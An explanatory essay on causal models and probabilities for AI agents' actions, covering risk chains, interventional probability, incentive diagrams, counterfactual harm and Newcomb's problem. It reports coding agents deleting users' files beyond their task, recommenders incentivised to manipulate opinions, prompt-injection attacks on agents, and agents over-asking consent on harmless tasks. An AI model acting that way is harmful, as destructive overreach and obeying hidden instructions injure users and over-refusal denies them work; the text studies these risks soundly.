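# Causal models of an agent's actions and the probabilities attached to them

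## Causal chains, scenarios and the probabilities attached to them

A causal model of an action describes, step by step, how the action could lead to its possible outcomes. Nuclear engineers built such models in the 1970s to estimate the chance of reactor accidents, and philosophers use them to analyse decisions. More recently, people who work on AI safety have begun to build them for AI agents, which are programs, usually built around a language model, that carry out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages.

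Estimating how likely an agent's action is to cause harm requires a causal chain and a probability for every link in it. A causal chain is a sequence of events from the action to the harm, each helping to bring about the next. People argue mostly about the probabilities, but the chain comes first because it determines what each number is a probability of. If the chain is wrong, multiplying the numbers correctly can still give the probability of something other than the harm in question.

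### A chain with two links

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to free some disk space, and the agent considers deleting a large old folder. The user loses work if the folder contains the only copy of some files and those files can't be recovered in the time the user has. One such folder in ten contains an only copy, and in half of those the files can't be recovered in time. The chance that deleting the folder loses work is therefore 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5 percent.

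The figures are fictitious, but such accidents do happen. The Tom's Hardware article *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it. The agent was running on a model from the AI company Anthropic.

The multiplication rests on the chain rule of probability. Write P(B | A) for the conditional probability of B given A, meaning the share of the A cases in which B also holds. Then

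P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

and for a longer chain

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁).

Each factor is conditional on everything before it. The rule holds for events in any order, whether or not one causes another. People put the events in causal order mainly because a link is easier to estimate when they already know what led up to it.

An analyst can easily drop the conditions by accident. Suppose the analyst looks up how often users fail to recover files from deleted folders of any kind. For nine folders in ten, another copy exists and recovery is trivial, so the overall failure rate is 5 percent. If the analyst uses that figure as the second probability, the product is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, a tenth of the right answer. The result is too low because the 5 percent rate includes folders with spare copies, while the scenario assumes there are none.

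The conditions should also include the action itself. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted about 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. According to *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), the deletion also took data that could have helped to reverse it. A recovery rate from ordinary disk failures, where the backups usually survive, would have been far too optimistic in this case. In another case, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, during a page-renumbering job. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) explains that the files were recovered only because Dropbox's version history was outside the agent's reach. The 0.5 in the example therefore depends heavily on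 what else the agent has permission to touch, and it would be wrong for an agent with wider permissions.

### A cause behind both the action and the harm

The 5 percent figure also depends on the assumption that the agent's choice to delete carries no information about the folder, which is often false. Suppose that in half of all cases a technician has already been through the disk and moved unique files elsewhere. The folder contains an only copy in 2 percent of the cases with a visit and 18 percent of the cases without one, so the average is still 10 percent. But the agent responds to traces of a visit, perhaps a note or a tidier directory, and has deleted the folder in 90 percent of the cases with a visit and 10 percent of the cases without one. Recovery of an only copy still fails half the time in both groups.

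Over 10,000 cases the numbers come out like this:

| | Cases | Agent deleted | Only copies among those | Losses in the logs | Losses if the agent deletes every folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician came | 5,000 | 4,500 | 90 | 45 | 50 |
| Technician did not come | 5,000 | 500 | 90 | 45 | 450 |
| All | 10,000 | 5,000 | 180 | 90 (1.8%) | 500 (5%) |

The logs list deletions and losses and have no field for the technician. An analyst who reads them finds 90 losses in 5,000 deletions, a rate of 1.8 percent, and may well conclude that deletion is fairly safe. The company then instructs the agent to delete every old folder regardless. The loss rate goes to 5 percent, although nothing about the disks or the backups has changed. What has changed is the mix of cases. Deletion costs the user files 1 percent of the time after a visit and 9 percent of the time without one, and the two overall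 rates weight those figures differently:

- in the logs, 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.018
- under the new instruction, 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.05

The 1.8 percent is an observational probability, which is how likely the outcome is among cases where someone saw the action occur. The 5 percent is an interventional probability, which is how likely the outcome is if something makes the action occur, regardless of what would normally have led to it. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, people write the first as P(loss | delete) and the second as P(loss | do(delete)).

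It takes a model with more in it than a table of frequencies to define the second quantity. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give the standard definition of a structural causal model. It has background variables, which stand for everything outside the model; the variables inside it; a rule for each inside variable that fixes its value from its direct causes and some of the background; and a probability distribution over the background. For the disk, let each u be a separate random number between 0 and 1. The rules are then:

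- T (technician came) is 1 if u₁ is below 0.5, otherwise 0
- C (only copy) is 1 if u₂ is below 0.02 when T = 1, or below 0.18 when T = 0
- D (agent deletes) is 1 if u₃ is below 0.9 when T = 1, or below 0.1 when T = 0
- B (backup fails or comes too late) is 1 if u₄ is below 0.5
- L (loss) = D × C × B

An intervention replaces one rule and leaves the others unchanged. For do(D = 1), the third line is replaced with "D is 1". The technician then no longer influences deletion, but still influences whether the folder contains an only copy, just as before. In a drawing of the model with an arrow from each cause to its effect, this erases the arrow into D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out that a randomised trial aims to do the same thing physically. If a coin flip decided which folders the agent deleted, the technician's visits would be equally common for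 deleted and kept folders, and the figure in the trial's logs would be about 5 percent.

Without a trial, the analyst can sometimes estimate the effect of deleting folders by adjustment. If someone adds the technician's visits to the logs, the analyst can take the loss rate within each group and weight it by how common that group is overall, as in the calculation for the new instruction above. This works because the visit comes before the deletion and accounts for all of the misleading association. It would fail if another unrecorded cause also influenced both the agent and the folder, and the analyst cannot rule that out from the logs alone. A different office might have no technician, with an only copy in 3.6 percent of folders and an agent that deletes half of the folders at random. Its logs would also show 5,000 deletions and 90 losses, but deleting all 10,000 folders there would cause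 180 losses, not 500. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that observational data almost never determine what an intervention would do without added assumptions about the causal structure.

In the disk example the two probabilities differ in size, but they can also support opposite choices. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a model of a disease to which some patients have a natural resistance. Only resistant patients develop a certain symptom, and physicians usually prescribe a drug when they see it, so the patients who take the drug are disproportionately resistant. Of those who take it, 74 percent survive, compared with 32 percent of those who do not. But the drug harms patients without resistance. If everybody were given the drug, 25 percent would survive, compared with 40 percent if nobody were.

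The error is hard to catch because an observational figure can pass every check against the data it came from. As long as the agent kept its old habits, a forecaster who attached 1.8 percent to each of its deletions would have excellent calibration, meaning that the stated probabilities would closely match how often the events happened. The forecast would become unreliable once someone used it to change those habits.

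According to the model, if the agent had also deleted the 5,000 folders it left alone, there would have been 410 losses among them, or 8.2 percent, because the technician never reached most of those folders. This is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened in the same case had something been different.

Counterfactuals about a single case are usually harder to determine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ted, who was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. Among people like Ted, 11 percent of those exposed and 6 percent of those not exposed develop the disease. Even if exposure is unrelated to susceptibility, the probability that Ted would have stayed healthy without the asbestos could be anywhere between 0.45 and 1. The range is this wide because the two rates do not determine how many of the exposed people who developed cancer would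 have developed it anyway.

### Risk as a list of scenarios

So far there has been one way for things to go wrong. Most actions have several, with different consequences, and a single probability of "harm" blurs them together. The usual remedy in engineering comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They argued that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each possible answer to the first question is a scenario, one specified path from a start to an end state. The risk is then the whole set of triplets

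R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage. In practice each sᵢ is a category of similar paths, and the categories must not overlap, or the same accident would count twice.

For the agent that deletes every folder, the list has three entries. In the first, another copy exists and there is no damage (probability 0.90). In the second, the folder contained the only copy and the user recovers it in time, with a delay of, say, a day (0.05). In the third, the folder contained the only copy, recovery fails and the work is lost (0.05). Kaplan and Garrick also add up the probabilities, starting with the worst scenario, to draw a "risk curve", which gives the probability of at least a given amount of damage. Here the probability of damage at least as bad as a day's delay is 0.10, and the probability of losing the work is 0.05.

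They objected to the common formula "probability times consequence". A 5 percent chance of losing 100 hours of work and a certain loss of 5 hours have the same product, but few people would regard them as the same risk. A decision-maker may have good reasons to reduce the list to one number in the end, but doing so discards information, so the list should come first.

The obvious weakness of any such list is that it can leave out causal paths, as the 48,000-file accident shows. According to Cross, the user had told the agent to modify only a test copy, but a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another, caused the agent to misread where the test copy ended. None of the three entries above covers that path, because all three assume that the agent deletes the folder it means to delete.

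Kaplan and Garrick's answer was to add a category called "other" and estimate its frequency as they would for any category. Even with no other evidence, the estimate can use the fact that nothing in that category has happened yet. Suppose an agent has made 500 deletions without a surprise. If every rate of surprises from 0 to 1 was considered equally likely at the start, Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives an expected rate of 1 in 502. TU Delft's textbook *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* still teaches the extra category.

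This method is a real but limited improvement on saying nothing. The 500 uneventful deletions are good evidence only about deletions of the same kind, by the same agent with the same permissions, and agents change quickly. The method also doesn't help much with the third member of the triplet, because it is unclear how much damage to enter for a scenario that nobody has imagined.

The contents of the list also depend on who writes it. Kaplan and Garrick mention a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching in was perfectly safe, while anyone who knew about the snake would have said it was very risky. Similarly, a user who knows nothing about the technician would assign deletion a 5 percent risk, while the technician, who has just finished moving the files, would assign it a 1 percent risk.

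Philosophers disagree about what the pᵢ measure. On one view, a probability is a frequency, the share of cases in some group (the reference class) in which the event occurs. On another, it is a physical tendency of a set-up to produce a certain result, such as a radium atom's tendency to decay within a year. On a third, it is a degree of belief, how confident a person is, or ought to be, given their evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) covers all three and the objections to each. Kaplan and Garrick used "probability" for the state of knowledge and "frequency" for the results of repeated trials, real or imagined. This let them combine the two. For example, an analyst might be 90 percent confident that the long-run loss rate is below 8 percent.

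Engineers draw a related distinction between chance variation ("aleatory" uncertainty) and lack of knowledge ("epistemic" uncertainty). *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) takes a pragmatic approach, classifying uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory if not. This folder either contains an only copy or it doesn't, so the 0.1 reflects ignorance, which the agent could reduce by searching the other drives before it deletes anything.

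### Eight cases

People have built causal structures for actions in many settings, and eight cases cover much of the range. The cases differ in where the structure came from, where the probabilities came from, and whether any later event could show the probabilities to be wrong. Some have little to do with AI but are useful partly because critics have had decades to criticize them.

The simplest causal model is an influence diagram of an agent's decision, which has separate nodes for the decision, the chance events and the things the agent values. In Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle about a very good predictor, the observational and interventional probabilities differ so much that they lead to different choices. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, used event trees to trace accidents forward from a first failure and fault trees to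 trace them backward from an unwanted result. A six-step argument about power-seeking AI applies the chain rule to a catastrophe with no precedent, so every factor has to be estimated by judgement. Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack cover a harm that already occurs but for which the data are patchy.

Two further cases concern programs that monitor an agent while it works. One, for household and driving agents, learns its probabilities from recorded behaviour, and the problem with the technician could easily recur at that step. The other, a proposed guardrail, would weigh many theories of how the world works before allowing an action. In the last case, climate researchers published detailed scenarios of future emissions and deliberately gave them no probabilities.

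## An agent's decision drawn as an influence diagram

The model of the disk cleanup had a rule for every variable, including the agent's choice to delete, but an influence diagram leaves the rule for that choice open. It has a decision node for what the agent chooses, a utility node for what the agent tries to maximise, and chance nodes for everything else. Decision analysts developed these diagrams to help people choose well. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict what a machine-learning system would do if training made it very good at its objective. These predictions need only the diagram's arrows, not any probabilities.

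### Building the diagram

One example from the literature is a program that chooses which posts to show a user and whose objective is clicks. Its diagram has a decision node for posts and a utility node for clicks, with an arrow from posts to clicks because people click on some posts more than others. Clicks also depend on what the user thinks by then, so the diagram needs a chance node for later opinions, with an arrow to clicks. The user's original opinions and the posts both shape the later opinions, so an arrow runs from each of them to that node.

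The program can't see opinions. It has a profile of the user, which reflects the original opinions, and it consults the profile before choosing. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. The finished diagram has six arrows:

- original opinions → profile
- profile → posts (the information link)
- original opinions → later opinions
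- posts → later opinions
- posts → clicks
- later opinions → clicks

The diagram becomes an ordinary structural causal model once it has a rule for each chance and utility node and a policy for picking posts given the profile.

### What the arrows imply

Everitt and colleagues give four tests. Each concerns one variable, X, and assumes that the agent makes a single decision and makes it optimally.

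| Property of X | Meaning | Test on the arrows | Nodes that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent would do better with X among its observations than without it | X comes before the decision, and a path from X to the utility stays open given the decision and the other observations | original opinions, profile |
| Response incentive | Every optimal policy responds to changes in X | After removal of useless information links, the arrows lead from X to the decision | original opinions, profile |
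| Value of control | The agent would do better if it could set X | After the same removal, the arrows lead from X to the utility | all except posts |
| Instrumental control incentive | The agent can affect its utility by influencing X | The arrows lead from the decision through X to the utility | later opinions, clicks |

Whether a path is open depends on what the agent knows. Knowing B blocks a chain A → B → C and a fork A ← B → C, because A then carries no further information about C along that path. The path A → B ← C is open only if the agent knows B or something downstream of B. An information link is useless if every path from the observation to the utility is blocked.

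The arrows lead forward from posts to clicks both directly and through later opinions, so later opinions pass the control test. The program may get more clicks by changing what the user thinks, for example by showing posts that stir up strong emotions if emotional users are easier to predict. Original opinions fail the test because no arrows lead to them from posts. They still have value of control, since a user who had started out with different opinions might click more, but the program cannot change them.

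Everitt and colleagues prove that no test based on the arrows alone could do better. If a variable fails the test, no set of rules and probabilities that fits the arrows produces the incentive, and if it passes, at least one such set does.

A failed test guarantees that the incentive is absent, so designers can use the method to check whether a change removes an incentive. Suppose they reward the program for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences instead of real clicks. The user's later opinions then have no path to the utility, so the program has no incentive to change them. This works only if the separate model predicts what the user would have clicked with their original opinions. The posts may still change opinions as a side effect, because the test covers only influence that serves the objective.

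The response test can find dependence on a variable that the agent never observes. In another of their examples, a university's program predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school an applicant attended, the school affects their education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects nothing else in the diagram, so its information link is useless and the test removes it. The path from race through high school to the prediction remains, so the best predictor may well treat an applicant differently because of race. Removing high school from the program's inputs cuts the path, but race then has value of information, so the program would use any new input that correlated with race.

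### Where the tests stop

A variable that passes the test may carry a strong incentive, a negligible one or none. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), a doctoral thesis that extends this work, lists the lack of information about strength among its main limitations. Whether people can control a system depends on exactly how it responds to their instructions, but an arrow shows only that it may respond.

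The arrows may be wrong, and data on the agent's decisions may not reveal the mistake. In an example from Carey, an agent sets D to 0 or 1, a second variable W copies D, and the utility is W + D. In a rival model, W also copies D, but the utility is 2 × D. Each decision has the same results in both models, so no record of decisions and results could distinguish them. Yet the agent has an incentive to control W only in the first model, where W affects the utility. Telling the models apart requires an intervention on W. With D at 1 and W held at 0, the utility is 1 in the first model and 2 in the second.

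Everitt and colleagues point out that designers often know the arrows because they chose the agent's inputs and objective. This explains how designers can know the arrow from the profile to posts, but not the one from posts to later opinions, which is a claim about human psychology.

Carey judges that the diagrams have succeeded at organising the subject. Researchers have used them to describe unfairness, manipulation and resistance to shutdown in one language, and to see that several proposed remedies share a structure. Carey calls their use in building safer systems a partial success. Researchers reduced the rate at which a recommender changed its users' preferences, but only in a toy model. Applying the remedy to a real recommender requires either the system's own causal model of manipulation or knowledge of how preferences would evolve without it, and designers usually have neither.

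The four tests also cover only one decision, but an agent that edits files for an hour makes hundreds. Carey extends some of the tests to several decisions. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) defines a broader class of models in which decisions recur and earlier events limit what the agent can choose.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

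Suppose the arrows are right and a perfect trial has supplied every interventional probability. The probability that an action harms someone can still be undetermined. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, who live or die as if untreated. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. If a patient's response to treatment is unrelated to whether they would have lived without it, 100 patients fare like this:

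| | 50 who would live untreated | 50 who would die untreated | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 50 live | 30 live, 20 die | 80 |
| Treatment 2 | 40 live, 10 die | 40 live, 10 die | 80 |

In a randomised trial, 80 percent of patients would survive with either treatment and 50 percent with a placebo. But treatment 1 kills nobody who would have lived untreated, while treatment 2 kills 10 such people for every 100 patients treated. The survival rates alone are compatible with anything from 0 to 20 such deaths per 100 for either treatment, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. The figure of 10 comes from the account of how treatment 2 works.

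Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action by comparison with a default action, which here is no treatment. If the action led to outcome y, the harm is

h = Σ P(y\* | what happened) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

The sum runs over the outcomes y\* that the default action could have had in that same case, and U is the utility of the person affected. The maximum ensures that only cases in which the person would have been better off add to the harm. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. On average,

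expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default = expected benefit − expected harm.

With a utility of 1 for survival and 0 for death, the left side is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for both treatments. The right side is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between them. A harm-averse agent subtracts an extra penalty proportional to the harm, so it picks treatment 1.

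The penalty can matter in practice. Richens and colleagues applied it to other researchers' model of doses of the drug aripiprazole, which was fitted to data from randomised trials. A dose somewhat lower than the most effective one had 90 percent less expected harm and only 2 percent less effect.

Ordinary caution is no substitute. In another example, a variance-averse AI assistant manages an investment. It will shrink or cancel the investment, but it never chooses a clever trade that would add $10 for certain. Its objective does not distinguish losses it causes from market swings that would have happened anyway.

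A designer could get the same effect by scoring deaths after treatment 2 as worse than deaths after treatment 1, but only while the patients stay the same. If treatment 1 becomes the one that kills and treatment 2 the one that sometimes does nothing, the penalty steers the agent towards the harmful choice. Richens and colleagues prove that for every objective that scores only the situation, the action and the outcome, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes the objective favour a needlessly harmful action, even if the agent retrains afterwards. The proof assumes that the user's preferences depend at least partly on outcomes, not only on the agent's action. It does not establish how likely anyone is to encounter such a change.

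### A rival definition of harm

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern start from a default utility, a level of wellbeing that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level and a different action would have led to a better one. When they test whether the action caused the outcome, they can hold some other facts as they actually were. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), they measure the harm against the alternative that gives the largest loss, without counting any wellbeing above the default level.

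With a cure as the default, they find that treatment 1 harms 16 percent of patients and treatment 2 harms 20 percent, compared with 0 and 10 percent in Richens and colleagues. Treatment 2 would have cured 80 percent of the 20 percent of patients who die after treatment 1, so treatment 1 harms 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of patients. The 20 percent for treatment 2 includes patients who would have died of the disease anyway, because the treatment killed them first.

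Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. *Counterfactual harm* replies in an appendix that the default is part of the question. If guidelines require a doctor to give treatment 1, treatment 1 is the default, and withholding it does harm.

The same appendix has a counterexample to the rival definition by Beckers and colleagues. A soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. One will shoot if an officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot if the officer does not, so the soldier dies either way. The officer stays on the bank. Under the rival definition, the officer has harmed the soldier, because the definition permits a comparison with a rescue in which neither sharpshooter fires, although that could never have happened.

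The counterexample is good, but the objection about defaults is also serious, and it applies to both sides. Beckers and colleagues themselves describe a case in which the choice of default changes which option looks safer. A patient can stay stable on medication, with a utility of 0.5, or have surgery that brings a full cure but carries a small risk p of death. If the default is full health, the medication causes a harm of 0.5 and the surgery an expected harm of only p. If the default is the patient's present state, the medication causes no harm and the surgery causes an expected harm of 0.5p.

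The probability that an agent's action will cause harm is incomplete without a baseline, the alternative that the action is compared with. If the action is deleting a folder, the natural baseline is leaving the folder alone. But inaction would be a poor baseline for an agent whose job is to raise alarms, because its silence could then never count as harmful.

### What a capable agent must have learned

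Calculating harm requires a causal model, which the people overseeing an agent may not have. There is some reason to think a capable agent has one. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it keeps its regret low across a large set of changes to that environment. Regret is the gap between the agent's results and the best possible results. If the agent is optimal after every change, the model is exact.

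The idea resembles inferring beliefs from bets. Suppose an agent can take a sure payoff or a gamble that pays 1 if some event happens, and an observer varies the sure payoff until the agent switches. An agent that bets well switches when the payoff equals the probability of the event, so the observer can infer the probability it acts on from the switching point. If the agent still bets well after someone has intervened on the environment, it must also be acting on roughly the right interventional probabilities. "Has learned a model" here means that an observer could reconstruct one from the agent's choices. The theorem does not imply that anyone could find the model by inspecting the agent's internals.

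*General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that pursue many goals in one environment. Here the world model is the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action. The theorem assumes a limit on the agent's regret for every goal in a large set. The error of the reconstructed model then shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals (the number of sub-goals in each).

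The assumption was false in the accompanying experiments, since the agent failed completely at some goals. The reconstruction still worked, and its average error fell at a similar rate, because the agent's average regret was low enough. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) also starts from the fact that no agent is equally good at every task. Its guarantees cover one transition at a time. If an agent is reliable at goals that depend on what a particular action does in a particular state, its implied prediction for that action in that state is nearly accurate.

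Carey is cautious about relying on Richens and Everitt's theorem. Real systems do not adapt to every change, so the theorem may not apply to them. An agent's knowledge may also be spread over millions of weights, where designers can't easily read or change it. The theorem guarantees only interventional probabilities, while harm, as the two treatments showed, depends on counterfactuals.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer who has watched an agent in only one environment can know about its choices elsewhere. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to some internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the observed environment.

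One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient. Two of them have blood pressure at a certain level, and B makes both of these types well while A makes only one well. The AI then has to treat people who all take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at this level. It has seen the other three types only at a different blood pressure, so it could believe anything about how they would respond at this one. Its estimate of B's advantage in recovery rate is 1/5 from the two familiar types, plus anything between −3/5 and 3/5 from the other three. The total lies between −2/5 and 4/5, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

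The range narrows if the new condition was common in the old environment, or if the observer has watched the AI in several environments. It widens if the AI's predictions are only approximately right. When Bellot and colleagues allowed an error of up to 0.1 in the probabilities, the range grew to between −0.55 and 0.88. If the AI knows that something will change but nobody knows how, the observer can't rule anything out from the AI's past behaviour.

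They also prove that an AI's behaviour puts only loose bounds on how much harm the AI expects its decisions to cause. Behaviour does not usefully constrain whether a decision is fair according to the AI's own model, meaning that the person affected would have fared equally well as a member of another group.

### Agents that draw a diagram before they act

If an agent's internal causal model is hard to recover, another option is to have the agent write one down. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, tried this with agents built on language models. Before starting a task, the language model builds an influence diagram from the user's instruction and the list of available actions. It labels each utility node as helpfulness or safety. A program converts the diagram to text, listing the nodes and arrows with their descriptions, and puts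 it at the start of the agent's prompt. The agent must then work out where it is in the diagram and what its next action could lead to. After each step, it may revise the diagram based on what it has seen. The agent is not asked to give probabilities.

Hahm and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks and compared it with earlier prompts that also told the agent to consider safety. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the underlying model, the results were:

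- On 35 risky tasks on a simulated phone, the agent refused 80 percent, a gain of 54 percentage points.
- On 4,050 cases of harmful code, refusals rose from 31 to 47 percent, and the share of cases in which the code did its damage fell from 54 to 42 percent.
- On 176 openly harmful requests, such as fraud, the agent refused 87 percent, a gain of 13 points.

Revising the diagram mattered most when the danger appeared partway through a task. In one phone task, the user asks the agent to follow a friend's suggestion in a text message, and the conversation turns out to be about planning a theft. Without revision, the agent refused only 37 percent of the phone tasks. Revision made almost no difference on the code cases, where the danger is usually visible from the start.

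The method roughly tripled the cost of each action. Some agents also completed up to 14 percent fewer of the harmless phone tasks, mostly because they stopped to ask for consent before reading messages.

It is hard to know how much of the gain came from the causal structure, because the agents with diagrams reasoned much more before each action than the agents with safety prompts. A plain list of possible consequences of the same length might have helped as much. All four models in the experiments date from 2024, so the refusal rates are a poor guide to current agents.

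The procedure also did not check whether the diagrams were true. A verifier program checked their form, looking for faults such as loops and disconnected nodes, and the content came from the language model's general knowledge. This became a weakness when attackers hid instructions in messages or posts that the agent would read. With a diagram, GPT-4o resisted seven of ten such attacks, compared with one of ten under the earlier safety prompt. But Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro resisted only one, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 resisted three, no more than before. Both sometimes added incorrect nodes to their diagrams in response to the hidden instructions.

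## Newcomb's problem and the probability of one's own act

An influence diagram becomes awkward if someone has already predicted the agent's choice, because another part of the diagram then depends on what the agent will decide. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

A player faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the player to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the player to take both. The player knows all of this.

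| | The million is there | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the player uses conditional probabilities. Given that the player takes one box, the million is there with probability 0.99, and given that the player takes both, with probability 0.01. The expected winnings are:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
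- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

But the predictor has left, and nothing the player does now can change what is in the box. Let p be the probability that the million is there. Then:

- one box: p × $1,000,000
- both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

The two calculations differ in the same way as the two loss rates in the disk example. Here the common cause is the player's way of thinking, which influences both the choice and the prediction. Intervening on the choice does not change what is in the box. The observational figure was a poor guide to action in the disk example, but some philosophers defend it as the right guide in Newcomb's problem.

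With these prizes, taking one box has the higher expected value in the first calculation whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 percent, so the conflict arises even if she is only slightly better than chance.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

Evidential decision theory rates an act A by the formula

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)

where the sum runs over the possible states S, and u is the utility of each outcome. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper described V in 1978 as the act's value as news. A high V means that the agent would be glad to learn that it was going to do A.

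Causal decision theory replaces the conditional probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces several versions. Gibbard and Harper, building on a suggestion by Robert Stalnaker, used

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) × u(A and S)

where A □→ S means "if the agent did A, S would hold". The sentence "if I took one box, the million would be there" is true if the million is there already, so its probability is p, and so is the probability of the matching sentence about taking both. These sentences cause trouble when the world is chancy. If nobody tosses a coin, it may be neither true nor false that it would have landed heads. David Lewis's version of 1981 avoids them:

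U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A and K)

Each K is a dependency hypothesis, a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now. Newcomb's problem has two, "the million is there whatever I do" and "the box is empty whatever I do". James Joyce uses the same formula in a 2009 talk, *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*.

Joyce proved in 1999 that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, some set of probabilities and utilities assigns higher expected utility to the options the person prefers. The theorem yields evidential or causal decision theory, depending on how one interprets the probability of a state if the agent performs an act. Consistency of preferences therefore can't settle which theory is right.

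The best argument for taking one box is that people who do so leave with $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for people who take both. If the predictor were certain to be right, the choice would seem to be between $1,000,000 and $1,000.

Causal decision theorists reply that every one-boxer could have had $1,000 more. A friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both boxes, whatever it contained. This reasoning is sound only if the act doesn't influence the state, and taking both boxes doesn't change what is in the opaque box. A student who argues "if I'm going to pass, studying is wasted effort, and if I'm going to fail, it's wasted too" is mistaken, because studying changes the chance of passing.

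Evidential reasoning looks plainly wrong in a hypothetical case where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Someone who enjoys smoking gains nothing by giving it up, since that doesn't remove the lesion. Yet evidential decision theory says to abstain, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion.

Ellery Eells defended evidential decision theory by pointing out that people can examine their own desires. A person who already feels the desire to smoke learns nothing more about the lesion from lighting a cigarette. This is the same adjustment as sorting the disk logs by whether the technician came. With it, the theory no longer advises against smoking, but it also recommends taking both boxes, because a player who knows their own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the prediction from the choice. The defence therefore gives up taking one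 box, the answer that attracted many people to the theory, and it works only for agents who know their own motives well.

Causal decision theorists explain one-boxers' larger winnings by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality. They can agree that anyone who expects to play should cultivate a disposition to take one box before the prediction, since doing so helps cause the million to be there. They still hold that taking one box is a mistake. This position is consistent, but it offers little reassurance to someone designing an agent, because a designer chooses the agent's dispositions.

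### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, looked for a single rule that takes one box and also smokes. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of AI alignment. Their agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure had a different output, instead of what would happen if its body did something different. In their notation, where E is an expected value and V the agent's utility, the three theories choose the a that maximises:

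- evidential: E(V | act = a)
- causal: E(V | do(act = a))
- functional: E(V | do(output of my decision function = a))

The graph for the functional theory has a node for the output of the decision function. Arrows run from this node to the act and to the prediction, because the predictor has worked through a model of the same function. Setting the node to "one box" gives a 99 percent chance of the million, and setting it to "both" gives a 1 percent chance, so the expected payoffs are again $990,000 and $11,000. In the smoking case, no arrow runs from the function to the lesion, so the agent smokes.

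To show that a predictor differs from a lesion, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a causal decision theorist the chance to make two binding promises in advance, one to take a single box and one not to smoke. The theorist would make the first promise and refuse the second. They also deny that the predictor rewards irrationality, arguing that the predictor responds only to what the player will choose, not to how the player decides.

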